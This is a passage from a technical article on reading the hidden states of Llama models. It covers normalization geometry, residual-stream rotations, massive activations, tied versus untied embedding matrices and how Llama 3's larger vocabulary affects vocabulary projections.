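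A hidden state has a mean of zero when it is at a right angle to the all-ones vector. One study ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured this angle. The average angle was 89.47° for Llama 2 7B and 90.01° for Llama 3 8B. Of the five models with LayerNorm, only GPT-2 XL was far from a right angle, at 101.48°. The study concludes that subtracting the mean is redundant at inference time because there is no mean to remove.

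The mean of the entries of h divided by r(h) equals the cosine of the angle between h and the all-ones vector. For Llama, that angle is 89.47°, which gives a ratio of 0.009, so centring such a state would barely change it. For GPT-2 XL, the ratio is −0.20, so centring matters there.

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed vector has a standard deviation of 1/64, so the angle between them is typically within about 0.9° of 90°. Both Llama means fall well inside that range, so the results don't show that training pushed the states away from the all-ones vector. Gupta and colleagues also note that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal, and that a large component along the all-ones vector would have been more surprising. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, has 1,600 dimensions and lies about eight standard deviations from 90°.

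The reported standard deviation for both Llama models is only 0.15°, much less than the 0.9° expected for random directions. Training may have reduced variation along the all-ones vector, or the states may share much of their direction, which would make their angles to any fixed vector similar. Repeating the measurement with other fixed vectors, such as random patterns of 1 and −1, would help distinguish these explanations.

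### What the gain does to direction

Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the norms turn the states. At the norm before attention, the mean angle between a state and its normalized copy was 17.1° in Llama 2 7B and 19.6° in Llama 3 8B. At the norm before the MLP, it was 23.5° and 24.6°. Dividing a vector by a positive number can't turn it, so in Llama these angles come entirely from the gain γ. (In LayerNorm, the centring and the bias can contribute as well.)

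The angles even tell us how uneven the gain is. If we weight each coordinate by its share of the state's squared length, then

tan(angle) = standard deviation of γ / mean of γ

An angle of 17.1° corresponds to a standard deviation of about 31% of the mean, and 19.6° to about 36%. For the norms before the MLP, the standard deviation is roughly 43% and 46% of the mean. These figures are averages over the norms inside all the layers, so they don't show how uneven the final norm's gain is.

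The gain also changes the lengths. Dividing by the RMS alone would give every state in these two models a length of 64, but the mean length after the attention norm was 26.2 in Llama 2 7B and 29.5 in Llama 3 8B. The gain thus cut the mean length by more than half in both models, although Gupta and colleagues call its effect on length marginal.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the gain vector also change systematically from layer to layer in Llama 2 7B, and suggests that the network has learned to encode the layer number this way. At least the change in size has a simpler explanation. Later blocks need larger outputs to influence a state with a larger norm, but weight decay discourages large matrices, so *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* attributes the larger outputs to the gains. Each block also already has its own weights, so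 it doesn't obviously need a signal for its depth.

### Rotating the whole stream

RMSNorm without a gain treats all directions alike. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, then

RMSNorm(Q · h) = Q · RMSNorm(h)

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this to prove that one can rotate the entire residual stream without changing what the model computes. The procedure has three steps:

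1. Fold every gain into the matrices that follow it, as with W̃ for the final norm.
2. Apply Q to the embeddings and to the output matrix of every block, so that the stream holds Q · h instead of h.
3. Apply the inverse of Q to every matrix that takes a normalized state as input, including W̃.

Folding has to come first because a gain that varies across coordinates would not commute with the rotation. In the toy model with h = (6, 8), a 45° rotation turns the state into about (−1.41, 9.90). The rows of W̃ change from (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) to about (1.41, 1.41) and (−0.35, 0.35). Multiplying the rotated state by these rows and dividing by r(h), which is still 7.07, gives 1.70 and 0.57, the same logits as before.

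LayerNorm doesn't allow this directly because its mean subtraction singles out the all-ones direction (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *SliceGPT* first moves the subtraction into the preceding matrices, which turns a LayerNorm network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied such a rotation to Llama 2 to make its numbers easier to store in four bits, which is hard when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The rotation spreads each coordinate evenly over all the others. In the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, the input to the MLP had large outliers before the rotation and none afterwards. The small loss of accuracy reported for the four-bit models comes from rounding, since the rotation leaves the output unchanged.

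This limits what we can learn from a single coordinate. Suppose coordinate 1415 has a huge value at the first token in a Llama model. A rotated copy of the model makes identical predictions for every text, but its coordinate 1415 may have an ordinary value. The huge value therefore depends on the particular set of weights, and the function the model computes doesn't require it. The same applies to the largest entry of a state and the number of entries near zero.

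The rotation does not change the lengths of hidden states, the angles between them, or the token scores from the folded matrix. A linear probe gives the same predictions if its vector w rotates with the states. Neurons in the MLPs also keep their values, because the rotation cancels before it reaches them.

Despite this invariance, coordinates may not be interchangeable in the weights Meta released. The gain has a separate value for each coordinate, and common optimizers rescale updates entry by entry, so training can favour particular coordinates. The invariance also gives no reason to distrust vocabulary projections, because the same Q has to apply throughout the network and W̃ rotates with it. nostalgebraist was worried about a different rotation at each layer.

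### The life cycle of massive activations

A few coordinates in Llama models reach far larger values than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found entries of around 2,600 in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. They call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in a state matrix met this definition. These were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, massive activations appeared only at the first token. In the 70B model, they also appeared at other punctuation and at words such as "of" and "and".

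Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer (block 4 of 64) adds these values to the residual stream. They stay almost constant through most of the network, until the MLP in the second-to-last layer (block 62) cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. An MLP can produce such values because it strongly amplifies inputs close to one particular direction. In Llama 3 8B, the cancellation happens only at block 64, the last one, so every state from the middle layers up to that block can contain these values.

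Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first in the prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried the whole vocabulary of Llama 2 7B in that position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced them. For Llama 3 8B, the share was 99.8%. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map moves the token's state towards the direction that the MLP amplifies.

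Massive activations last because pre-normalization does not rescale the stream itself, and the other blocks can do little to change such a long state. In Llama 2 7B, the two massive activations of a typical first token, about 2,557 and −1,507, give its state a length of roughly 2,970. Gupta and colleagues found a mean length of 44.3 for this model. A block output of length 4, perpendicular to the state, would turn a state of average length by about 5°, but the first token's state by less than 0.1°.

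They measured a similar gap in Llama 3 8B, with a mean length of 12.1 and a maximum of 549. The difference between the two models' means is not meaningful by itself. In an untied model, multiplying W_E and all block output matrices by ten would make every state ten times as long without changing any prediction, apart from the effect of ε.

### How they distort readings

At the first token, RMSNorm divides every entry by a large number. For the Llama 2 7B state above, r(h) is about 46, so before the gain is applied, the two massive activations become 55 and −33, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. In a state of average length, that entry would become 0.29, so the other entries are nearly 70 times smaller after the norm than they would be at an ordinary position.

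A vocabulary projection of this state is then approximately

logits ≈ 55 · (column 1415 of W̃) − 33 · (column 2533 of W̃)

This follows from the formula and the measured magnitudes. The result hardly depends on which token comes first, and the same list of tokens should appear at every layer from the second to about the thirtieth. If the model's unembedding matrix gives these two columns little weight, the projection will instead be nearly flat. In either case, the projection may change abruptly when block 62 cancels the values, even if the model has computed nothing new about the text. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break is affected too.

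Cosine similarities between such states are just as uninformative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the states of different tokens with massive activations varied before block 4 but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. If two states share the large values above and their remaining parts are perpendicular and each 44 long, their cosine similarity is about 0.9998.

Even comparing these states with the all-ones vector doesn't reveal them. The two values above give an angle of about 89.7°, because a vector concentrated in two of 4,096 coordinates can't have a large component along a vector spread over all of them. So an average angle near 90° is not evidence that the model uses the coordinates evenly.

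One token can also dominate an average. Suppose a prompt for Llama 3 8B has 100 tokens. The first token's state has length 549, and the others have length 12. The first token raises the mean length from 12 to 17.4. It has a greater effect on the mean vector, to which it contributes a vector of length 5.5. The other 99 tokens together contribute a vector of length only about 1.2 if their directions are unrelated. If two unrelated prompts share the same first-token state, their mean vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, which is easy to mistake for a sign of similar content.

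Leaving out the affected positions, or dividing each state by its length before averaging, reduces the problem. Ignoring the massive values themselves loses little information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them in Llama 2 7B with their average over 100 texts, accuracy on a set of benchmarks went from 68.95% to 68.94%.

Setting the same few values to zero in the running model, however, reduced accuracy to 36.75%, while zeroing an equal number of ordinary entries did no harm. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the beginning-of-text token included and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity on WikiText rose from 9.07 to 6,249 when they set the values to zero, but did not change when they replaced them with their mean. The model thus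 depends on these values as constants. Zeroing the values in GPT-2 raised its perplexity only from 30.42 to 30.57, so results from GPT-2 are a poor guide to how Llama reacts.

### What happens with other norms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether pre-normalization is responsible by training a Llama-style 7B model from scratch on 100 billion tokens and varying its normalization. They recorded the largest activation and the share of attention heads with an attention sink. A sink is a token early in the text that receives more than 30% of a head's attention on average. In Llama models, tokens with massive activations often act as sinks.

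| Norms | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization, as in Llama | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Additional RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Output norm, with the input norm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The output norm limits how much one block can add to the stream. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so a few huge entries can't make all the others small. Both changes greatly reduced the largest activation without making the model worse at predicting text, and the attention sinks remained. Neither language modelling nor attention sinks therefore require massive activations.

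The experiment tests pre-normalization less directly than its description as an ablation suggests, because the variant in the second row keeps the norm before each block and adds another after it. No variant uses the original transformer's arrangement. The results still show that the choice and placement of norms strongly affect the size of the largest activations. Training also affects their size. With Llama's norms unchanged, the largest activation rose to 12,275 without weight decay and fell to 1,848 after twice as many training tokens. A threshold for spotting massive activations in one Llama model may therefore not suit another, even if both have the same architecture.

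## Separate and shared embedding matrices

A tied Llama model uses the rows of W_U as its input embeddings, while an untied model learns a separate matrix for them. This difference affects vocabulary projections most in the early layers, where few block outputs have been added to the input embedding.

### Which models share one matrix

As far as the released files and documentation show, Meta tied the two matrices only in the small Llama 3.2 models, 1B and 3B. Their weight matrices add up to 1.24 and 3.21 billion parameters with one shared matrix, or 1.50 and 3.61 billion with two. Meta's model card lists 1.23 and 3.21 billion, close to the totals for a shared matrix.

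The best evidence for the earlier releases is a conversion script for Llama checkpoints, which nkandpa2 adapted in *Script for converting a lingua checkpoint to an HF llama model*. The adapted version turns tying on for Llama 3.2 and off for Llama 1, 2, 3 and 3.1. It has no option for Llama 3.3, but users can check that model's configuration. Copies of individual models' configuration files agree with the script. The table lists these settings with the size of one matrix (vocabulary size times width).

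| Model | W_E and W_U | Weights in one matrix | Share of the whole model | Source of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | untied | 131 million | 1.9% | Configuration on Hugging Face |
| Llama 2 7B | untied | 131 million | 1.9% | Configuration on Hugging Face |
| Llama 3 8B | untied | 525 million | 6.5% | Configuration on Hugging Face |
| Llama 3.2 3B | tied | 394 million | 12.3% | Model card by Meta |
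| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 263 million | 21.3% | Configuration on Hugging Face |

Llama 3 8B has two embedding matrices, each with 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million weights. The 1B model is half as wide, so its one matrix is half as large, but that is still more than a fifth of the model's weights. A second matrix would add about as many weights as four of its 16 layers, which have about 61 million each. In the 70B models of the Llama 3 generation, one matrix is only about 1.5% of the total, so sharing it would save little.

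The configuration alone isn't enough to tell whether a modified model's embedding matrices are tied. In the forum thread *Error when converting huihui-ai/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct-abliterated*, Felladrin reported that a converter rejected two modified versions of Llama 3.2 3B because their files contained a separate output matrix. The first model's configuration listed the matrices as tied. Having two matrices in a file doesn't prove that a model is untied either, since they may be identical copies. The safest check is to load the model and compare W_E and W_U entry by entry.

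### The first state through W_U

Let e_t be the row of W_E for the input token t, and u_j the row of W_U for some token j. The first hidden state is e_t, so its vocabulary projection gives token j the score

score(j) = Σ_i γ_i · u_j,i · e_t,i / r(e_t)

In a tied model, u_j is the same vector as e_j. The score is then a dot product between two rows of one matrix, with each coordinate weighted by the final gain γ. If all rows had the same length and all gains were equal, the input token would always have the highest score, because no vector of the same length has a larger dot product with e_t than e_t itself.

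In real models, embedding rows differ in length and gains are uneven, so the input token doesn't always score highest. Take the gain (2, 0.5) from the earlier toy model, an input token with the row (1, 2), and another token with the row (2, 1). Without the gain, the input token scores 3.16 and the other token 2.53. With the gain, the two scores swap. A token with a very long row can also outscore the input token. Still, the input token and tokens with similar embeddings should rank high in Llama 3.2 1B.

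The formula also shows why such a list is a poor prediction of the next token. In a tied model, swapping t and j leaves the sum unchanged. Apart from the difference in the divisor r, the first state can't give "York" a high logit after "New" without also giving "New" a high logit after "York". Real text isn't symmetric in this way, so the attention and MLP blocks have to add the information about token order.

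An untied model doesn't have this restriction. Training can align the W_U row for "York" with the W_E row for "New" without also aligning the W_U row for "New" with the W_E row for "York". The projection of the first state may therefore show likely next tokens, or it may show nothing recognizable. Rimsky found that the first layer of Llama 2 7B acted like a table of word pairs, which fits the first possibility. But she decoded vectors from inside that layer, so her finding doesn't show what W_E and W_U do on their own.

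Training an untied model does not require W_U to give the input token a high score when applied to the first state. Suppose a model has four coordinates, its input embeddings use only the first two, and W_U has nonzero entries only in the last two. Projecting the first state then gives every token a score of zero. The state still identifies the input token, because it is a copy of that token's row in the input embedding matrix (assuming no two rows are identical). The first layers could move this information into the last two coordinates, and the model would work normally.

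An unreadable projection from an early layer of Llama 2 or Llama 3 8B does not show that the state lacks information. Because GPT-2 ties its embedding matrices, readers of nostalgebraist's results could use the rank of the input token to judge how much of the input the early layers preserved. But in an untied Llama model, a low rank may only mean that training never made W_U respond to that token's input embedding.

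### Reading early states against W_E

For an untied model, a simple alternative is to compare the hidden state with the rows of W_E, for example by cosine similarity. The closest row to h_0 is always the input token's own, with a similarity of 1, so comparing h_0 only checks that the code works. From the first layer onward, the comparison can show for how many layers the state stays close to the input token's embedding, and whether it moves toward another token's.

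Comparing a hidden state with the rows of W_E requires choosing a similarity measure. An untied model uses W_E only to look up vectors and never multiplies a hidden state by it, so training provides no norm or gain for this comparison. A plain dot product favours long rows. Cosine similarity removes that effect, but all rows may share a direction, which makes them look more alike than they are. Subtracting the average row from both the embeddings and the state reduces this problem.

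Comparing a state with the rows of W_E also identifies tokens as inputs, while later layers work toward scores for the next token. A state can therefore move away from every row of W_E as the model develops its prediction. Attention also passes information from other positions through the value and output matrices, and the result need not have the form of an input embedding. At the first token of a text, the massive activations would dominate the comparison just as they dominate a projection through W_U.

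Even a close match may be weak evidence about meaning. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) searched for the nearest neighbours of words in the input embeddings of six models, including the tied Llama 3.2 1B. Most neighbours were the same word with different capitalisation, a leading space or leading punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, an untied model with 671 billion weights, all five nearest neighbours of "run" were such variants, rather than "running", "runner" or "ran".

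Shravan subtracted the average embedding before measuring similarity and found the pattern in both tied and untied models. The paper proposes a replacement for learned embedding tables, and the result supports that proposal, so an independent replication on more Llama models would be useful. If the result holds, ten variants of one word at the top of a W_E reading are a single finding about which word is present.

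### What tying does to the shared matrix

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that tying moved a model's first states further from its final predictions, although using the same matrix at both ends might be expected to bring them closer. The experiments did not include any Llama model.

In their main comparison, Lopardo and colleagues used two versions of OLMo-1B, a fully open language model. The February 2024 version is tied and the July 2024 version is untied, which gives three matrices: the tied matrix, the untied input matrix and the untied output matrix. For each pair of matrices, they measured the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors and averaged it over all tokens. They did this without any adjustment, after the best rotation of one matrix onto the other, and after the best linear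 map.

| OLMo-1B matrices compared | No adjustment | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |

The value of 0.012 matters most for vocabulary projections. The untied input and output matrices belong to the same model and share one residual stream, so a projection applies no rotation or map between them. On average, a token's input vector is almost at a right angle to its output vector, so W_U gives no special score to the input token. A repeat of this measurement on Llama 3 8B should use the folded matrix W̃, because the gain changes the directions of the output vectors.

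The other two unadjusted values are much less informative. They come from comparing separately trained models, whose coordinates have no reason to correspond, so values near zero are expected.

After the linear map, the tied matrix is more similar to the untied output matrix (0.719) than to the untied input matrix (0.525). A linear map with 2,048 by 2,048 free values can make even unrelated matrices look somewhat alike, but both results are well above what random matrices would give. For random matrices with OLMo-1B's width and about 50,000 tokens, the expected similarity is about √(2,048/50,000), or 0.20.

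The tied matrix is also closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix when similarity is measured by the overlap between each token's ten nearest neighbours. In OLMo, the tied matrix shares 73% of these neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. In Qwen3, where the tied model has 4 billion weights and the untied model has 8 billion, the overlaps are 71% with the output matrix and 37% with the input matrix.

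The third pair, the tied GPT-Neo 2.7B and the untied Pythia 2.8B, is weaker evidence. The overlaps between the models are 41% and 37%, while Pythia's own input and output matrices share 61% of their neighbours. The differences between the two models therefore seem to matter more than the role of each matrix.

### Why the output side dominates

Part of the explanation is that each training update changes every row of W_U, but in the input embedding matrix it changes only the rows for tokens that occur in the text. In a tied model, both kinds of update apply to the same matrix.

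Lopardo and colleagues recorded these updates while training a tied OLMo-1B. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side accounted for about 70% of the gradient, measured by its length, and the input side for about 30%. In the untied version, the output matrix moved further from its starting values than the input matrix did. After 20,000 steps, the output matrix's similarity to its starting values was about 0.56, and the input matrix's was 0.87.

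To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance to an output matrix, they trained two tied OLMo-1B models from scratch for 10,000 steps (20 billion tokens). In one, they multiplied the gradient from the input side by five. They compared both with the untied model at the same step.

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
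| Input gradient multiplied by 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both values moved in the expected direction, which Lopardo and colleagues take as evidence of a causal role. But the changes are small. After 1,000 steps, even a factor of ten had changed the values only from 0.172 to 0.173 and from 0.197 to 0.190. Each setting also had only one training run, so we don't know how much the values would vary between runs.

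The size of the intervention makes the small effect more puzzling. If the input side normally provides 30% of the gradient, multiplying its gradient by five should raise that share to about 68%, as long as nothing else changes. Yet the shared matrix remained much closer to the output matrix. Gradient length may be only part of the explanation, and the direction of the updates, or its consistency, could also matter.

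The intervention did not improve the model either. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 35.71 to 36.64, and the results on other benchmarks were mixed.

### Readable in tokens, but further from the prediction

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a tuned lens for each model and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final output, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Before any layer had run, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits for the untied one. The gap narrowed over the following layers.

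This is consistent with the point that tying makes the first state readable. Tying helps the projection identify the input token, but doesn't bring it closer to the model's prediction of the next token. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the first state at the last position is the embedding of "is". A tied model's projection should rank "is" and its variants high, which correctly identifies the input. The same list is wrong as a guess at the next token, because the model's final prediction is "Berlin".

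In both models, the first state identifies the current token and nothing else about the text, so one can predict from it only which tokens usually follow "is". The divergence measures how well the lens makes that prediction. The gap of about two bits therefore doesn't mean that the tied model's first state contains less information.

How long the maps train may also affect the result. For the other two pairs, the divergences at the input were about 17 bits for GPT-Neo (tied) against 7 for Pythia (untied), and about 25 bits for Qwen3 4B (tied) against 12 for Qwen3 8B (untied). Both tied models' divergences are larger than guessing every token with equal probability could give, if the divergence is measured from the final distribution, as is usual for the tuned lens. The limit for such a guess is 15.6 bits with GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens and about 17.2 bits with Qwen3's roughly 150,000.

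The lenses for the two tied models thus did worse than a guess that gives every token equal probability, which suggests that their maps were far from fully trained. One possible reason is that tuned-lens maps usually start by leaving the state unchanged, so in a tied model the lens initially favours the input token and training has to undo this. All maps in a comparison were trained for the same number of steps, and the tied models' maps may have needed more. The divergences are still evidence that these models' states are harder to translate into predictions, but they do not reliably measure how much harder.

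The paired models differ in more than whether their embedding matrices are tied. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the dataset, GPT-Neo and Pythia differ in architecture, and the untied Qwen3 model is twice as large as the tied one. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate for the difference at the input, so a higher divergence at the input does not necessarily make the finished model worse.

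Comparing Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B is no cleaner, because the models differ in size and in how Meta made them. Meta says it used pruning, which removes parts of a network, to make the small models, and then trained them partly on the output scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The tied matrix in Llama 3.2 1B may therefore have a different history from the one in OLMo-1B, which started from random values. A proper test would be to train the same Llama architecture twice on the same data, changing only whether W_E and W_U are tied.

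The symmetry of the first state's scores is certain for Llama 3.2 1B because it follows from the equations. Until someone runs that test, the bias toward an output matrix and the higher divergence at the input remain reasonable expectations based on other model families.

### Reading weights from early layers

The same problem arises when researchers project weights instead of hidden states. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) introduce ROTATE, a method for splitting the weight vectors of MLP neurons into directions that each favour a few tokens. For their main experiments, they chose layers based on whether the model was tied. In the tied Gemma-2-2B, they studied layers 4 and 18, arguing that projecting early weights is geometrically valid in that model. In the untied Llama 3.1 8B, they used only layers 18 and 22, where they expected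 the residual stream to match W_U best.

An additional test of Llama's layers 4 and 8 gave results above chance, though weaker than at layer 18. On one of the two measures, Llama's layer 4 did slightly better than Gemma's. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that tying is irrelevant, but W_U can evidently be used to read some information from an early layer of an untied model.

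Which matrix to use depends on what the weight vector does. A neuron's input vectors determine which states activate it, and in the first layers those states still contain the input embeddings. For an untied model, it makes sense to multiply each coordinate of these vectors by the gain of the norm before the MLP, then compare them with W_E. This shows how the token's own embedding affects the neuron, but leaves out what attention has added.

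A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, so W̃ is the right matrix for computing its direct contribution to the logits. This is true in every layer, including layer 0, and in both tied and untied models. But a neuron in an early layer may matter mainly because later blocks use its output, and neither W̃ nor W_E can show that effect.

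## The 128k-token vocabulary of Llama 3

A vocabulary projection returns tokens, so researchers can only use it to identify things that have a token in the tokenizer. Llama 1 and Llama 2 have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3 has about 128,000. The larger vocabulary has single tokens for more things, but it also changes the scale of the probabilities, ranks and entropies that researchers compute from the projection.

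All Llama tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. The pieces that were merged to form a longer token remain in the vocabulary, even if they hardly ever occur outside that token.

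According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 100,000 of the new tokens come from OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer library, and Meta added 28,000 for languages other than English. On a sample of English text, the average token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so 1,000 characters take about 254 tokens instead of 315. This gain comes from the tiktoken tokens, since the 28,000 that Meta added made no difference to English. With 256 special tokens, the released matrices have 128,256 rows.

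### What one token can name

The table shows how the tokenizers split some pieces of text, and the most that a projection could show just before each one.

| Text | Model | Tokens | Best possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| northeastern | Llama 2 | " n", "ort", "he", "astern" | " n" |
| Hawaii | Llama 2 | " Hawai", "i" | " Hawai" |
| hawaii | Llama 2 | " ha", "w", "ai", "i" | " ha" |
| Mediabestanden (Dutch, "media files") | Llama 2 | one token | the whole word |
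| 花 (Chinese, "flower") | Llama 2 | one token | the whole word |
| 417 | Llama 2 | "4", "1", "7" | "4" |
| 417 | Llama 3 | one token | the whole number |
| $PostalCodesNL | Llama 3 | one token | the whole code identifier |

The English splits come from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't give Llama 3's splits for the same words. Vocabulary size isn't enough to infer them, so anyone comparing the two models should run both published tokenizers on every answer word, with a leading space if the word follows a space in the prompt. The tokenizer may also add a beginning-of-text token, which isn't part of the word.

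For a word with several tokens, a projection shows only the first factor of the word's probability:

P(northeastern) = P(" n") · P("ort" | " n") · P("he" | " n", "ort") · P("astern" | " n", "ort", "he")

The other factors are computed at later positions, after the model has received the earlier pieces. Since " n" can begin many other words, a high score for it is weak evidence that the model is about to write "northeastern".

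Numbers show the same problem clearly. Llama 2 splits them into digits, while Llama 3, like the OpenAI tokenizer it extends, keeps up to three digits together. If both models have to add 400 and 17, a projection from Llama 3 can distinguish 417 from 418. A projection from Llama 2 at the same point shows "4" for both, and for 42 as well. The correct first token may thus appear in an earlier layer of Llama 2 simply because it requires less of the calculation. (In both models, a space before a number is a separate token, so the projection has to start after that space.)

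### How the models assemble words from pieces

The hidden state at the last piece of "northeastern", "astern", could represent the whole word, even though the word has no token of its own and therefore no row in W_E or W_U. Two studies found evidence that this happens in the early layers.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text to predict, from a hidden state, the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens. They trained separate probes for every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tested the probes on prompts about known subjects, such as films and places, that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3), and on words from 500 Wikipedia articles.

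At the last token of a subject or word, the probes quickly became unable to identify that token and the ones before it. In "Star Wars", for example, probes soon can no longer identify "Star" from the state at "Wars". The drop was much weaker at first and middle tokens and absent at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole.

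The probes show that information is lost, but not that anything replaces it. A linear probe can also fail when the information is still present in a form it can't detect. The test for multi-token words is also rough. Feucht and colleagues split the articles at spaces, so a word with a comma attached counts as a multi-token word.

They used the effect to look for word-like units in text. Let δ be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe gives the correct token. For a sequence of n tokens, the erasure score is

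ψ = (δ_self + Σ ± δ) / (1 + 2n)

The term δ_self measures how much harder it becomes to recover the last token from its own state. The sum applies the same measure to the two tokens before each position, adding the value if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and subtracting it if the token lies outside. A high score therefore means that tokens inside the sequence have become harder to recover from the states, while those around it have not.

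On the Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 repeated sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. Multi-token words or named entities made up 44.9% of the sequences for Llama 2 but only 5% for Llama 3. Llama 3's list contained longer units, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", which Feucht and colleagues attribute to Llama 3's larger vocabulary. Another possible explanation is that the score works less well on Llama 3. The method found only 1.6% of multi-token words for Llama 2 and 0.1% for Llama 3, so neither list is a complete record of what the model treats as a unit.

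#### Reading the assembled word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for a representation of the whole word in the hidden states, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They first took 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings at the end. A classifier that compares each hidden state with its four nearest neighbours was close to chance at separating words from nonwords in the first layers, but reached 89% accuracy by layer 13. It reached only 61% when it used the second-to-last token instead of the last, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

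Kaplan and colleagues then split words that normally have one token into several, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, the state at "ts" should resemble the embedding of "cats". They compared the states with the rows of W_E rather than W_U to identify the current word, not the next one. The correct word ranked first more than 80% of the time at layer 15, and 93.2% of the words ranked first in at least one layer. With typos instead of clean splits, the correct word ranked first about 40% of the time at the best layer. These results also show that W_E can still be useful for reading the middle layers of an untied Llama model.

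Words without a token of their own have no row to compare, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model express it in words. Kaplan and colleagues prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state in place of the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B spelled out the correct word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with the states from every layer.

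The best layer thus depends on the method. It is around layer 15 for the comparison with W_E and layers 5 to 7 for Patchscopes. Since the two tests used different words, the gap doesn't show that the model assembles one kind of word later. The model may also need several more layers before the state resembles an input embedding.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the model assembles split words in two steps. In 5,571 two-token words, the last token attended unusually strongly to the first in layers 1 and 2, and less than neighbouring tokens normally do in most later layers. MLPs then added vectors that resemble the complete word. When they removed only those MLP outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers for each word, they could recover 18% of split words such as "eat" + "ing", down from 85%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

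Part of that drop follows from the test's design, because they removed the outputs that resembled the word and then measured how much the state resembled it. Their second test avoids this by measuring the model's answers. They split country names into two tokens and asked the model for each country's capital. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% with random MLP outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs that resembled the country's name removed. This is better evidence that the model uses the assembled word.

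Llama 3 8B showed similar trends and rebuilt more of the misspelled words and multi-token words. However, its larger vocabulary changes which words are split into several tokens, so the two models' success rates were measured on different sets of words.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave Llama 2 new tokens for such words. They mapped each word's assembled state into the spaces of W_E and W_U, added the results to the matrices as new rows, and trained a small correction on 20 million tokens with the rest of the model frozen. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted the new token correctly in 40.2% of cases, while the original model predicted the first piece of those words correctly in 41.3%. A vocabulary projection with these rows could return whole words that the tokenizer splits. But the model never used the rows in its original training, so their scores are closer to a probe's output than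 to an ordinary projection's.

### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

The limits of the vocabulary matter most when researchers use projections to identify the language a model works in. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 with four French words and their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word to translate. For "fleur", the correct next token was 花. They projected the last position's state at every layer and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent, here "flower".

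In Llama 2 70B, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first 40 layers, where the distribution was almost uniform. The English word dominated from layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten. The order was the same in the 7B and 13B models. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its maps are trained to reproduce the final, non-English prediction and could hide the earlier English one.

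They chose Chinese as the main test because they could find 139 words with one token in each language. Coverage was much worse elsewhere:

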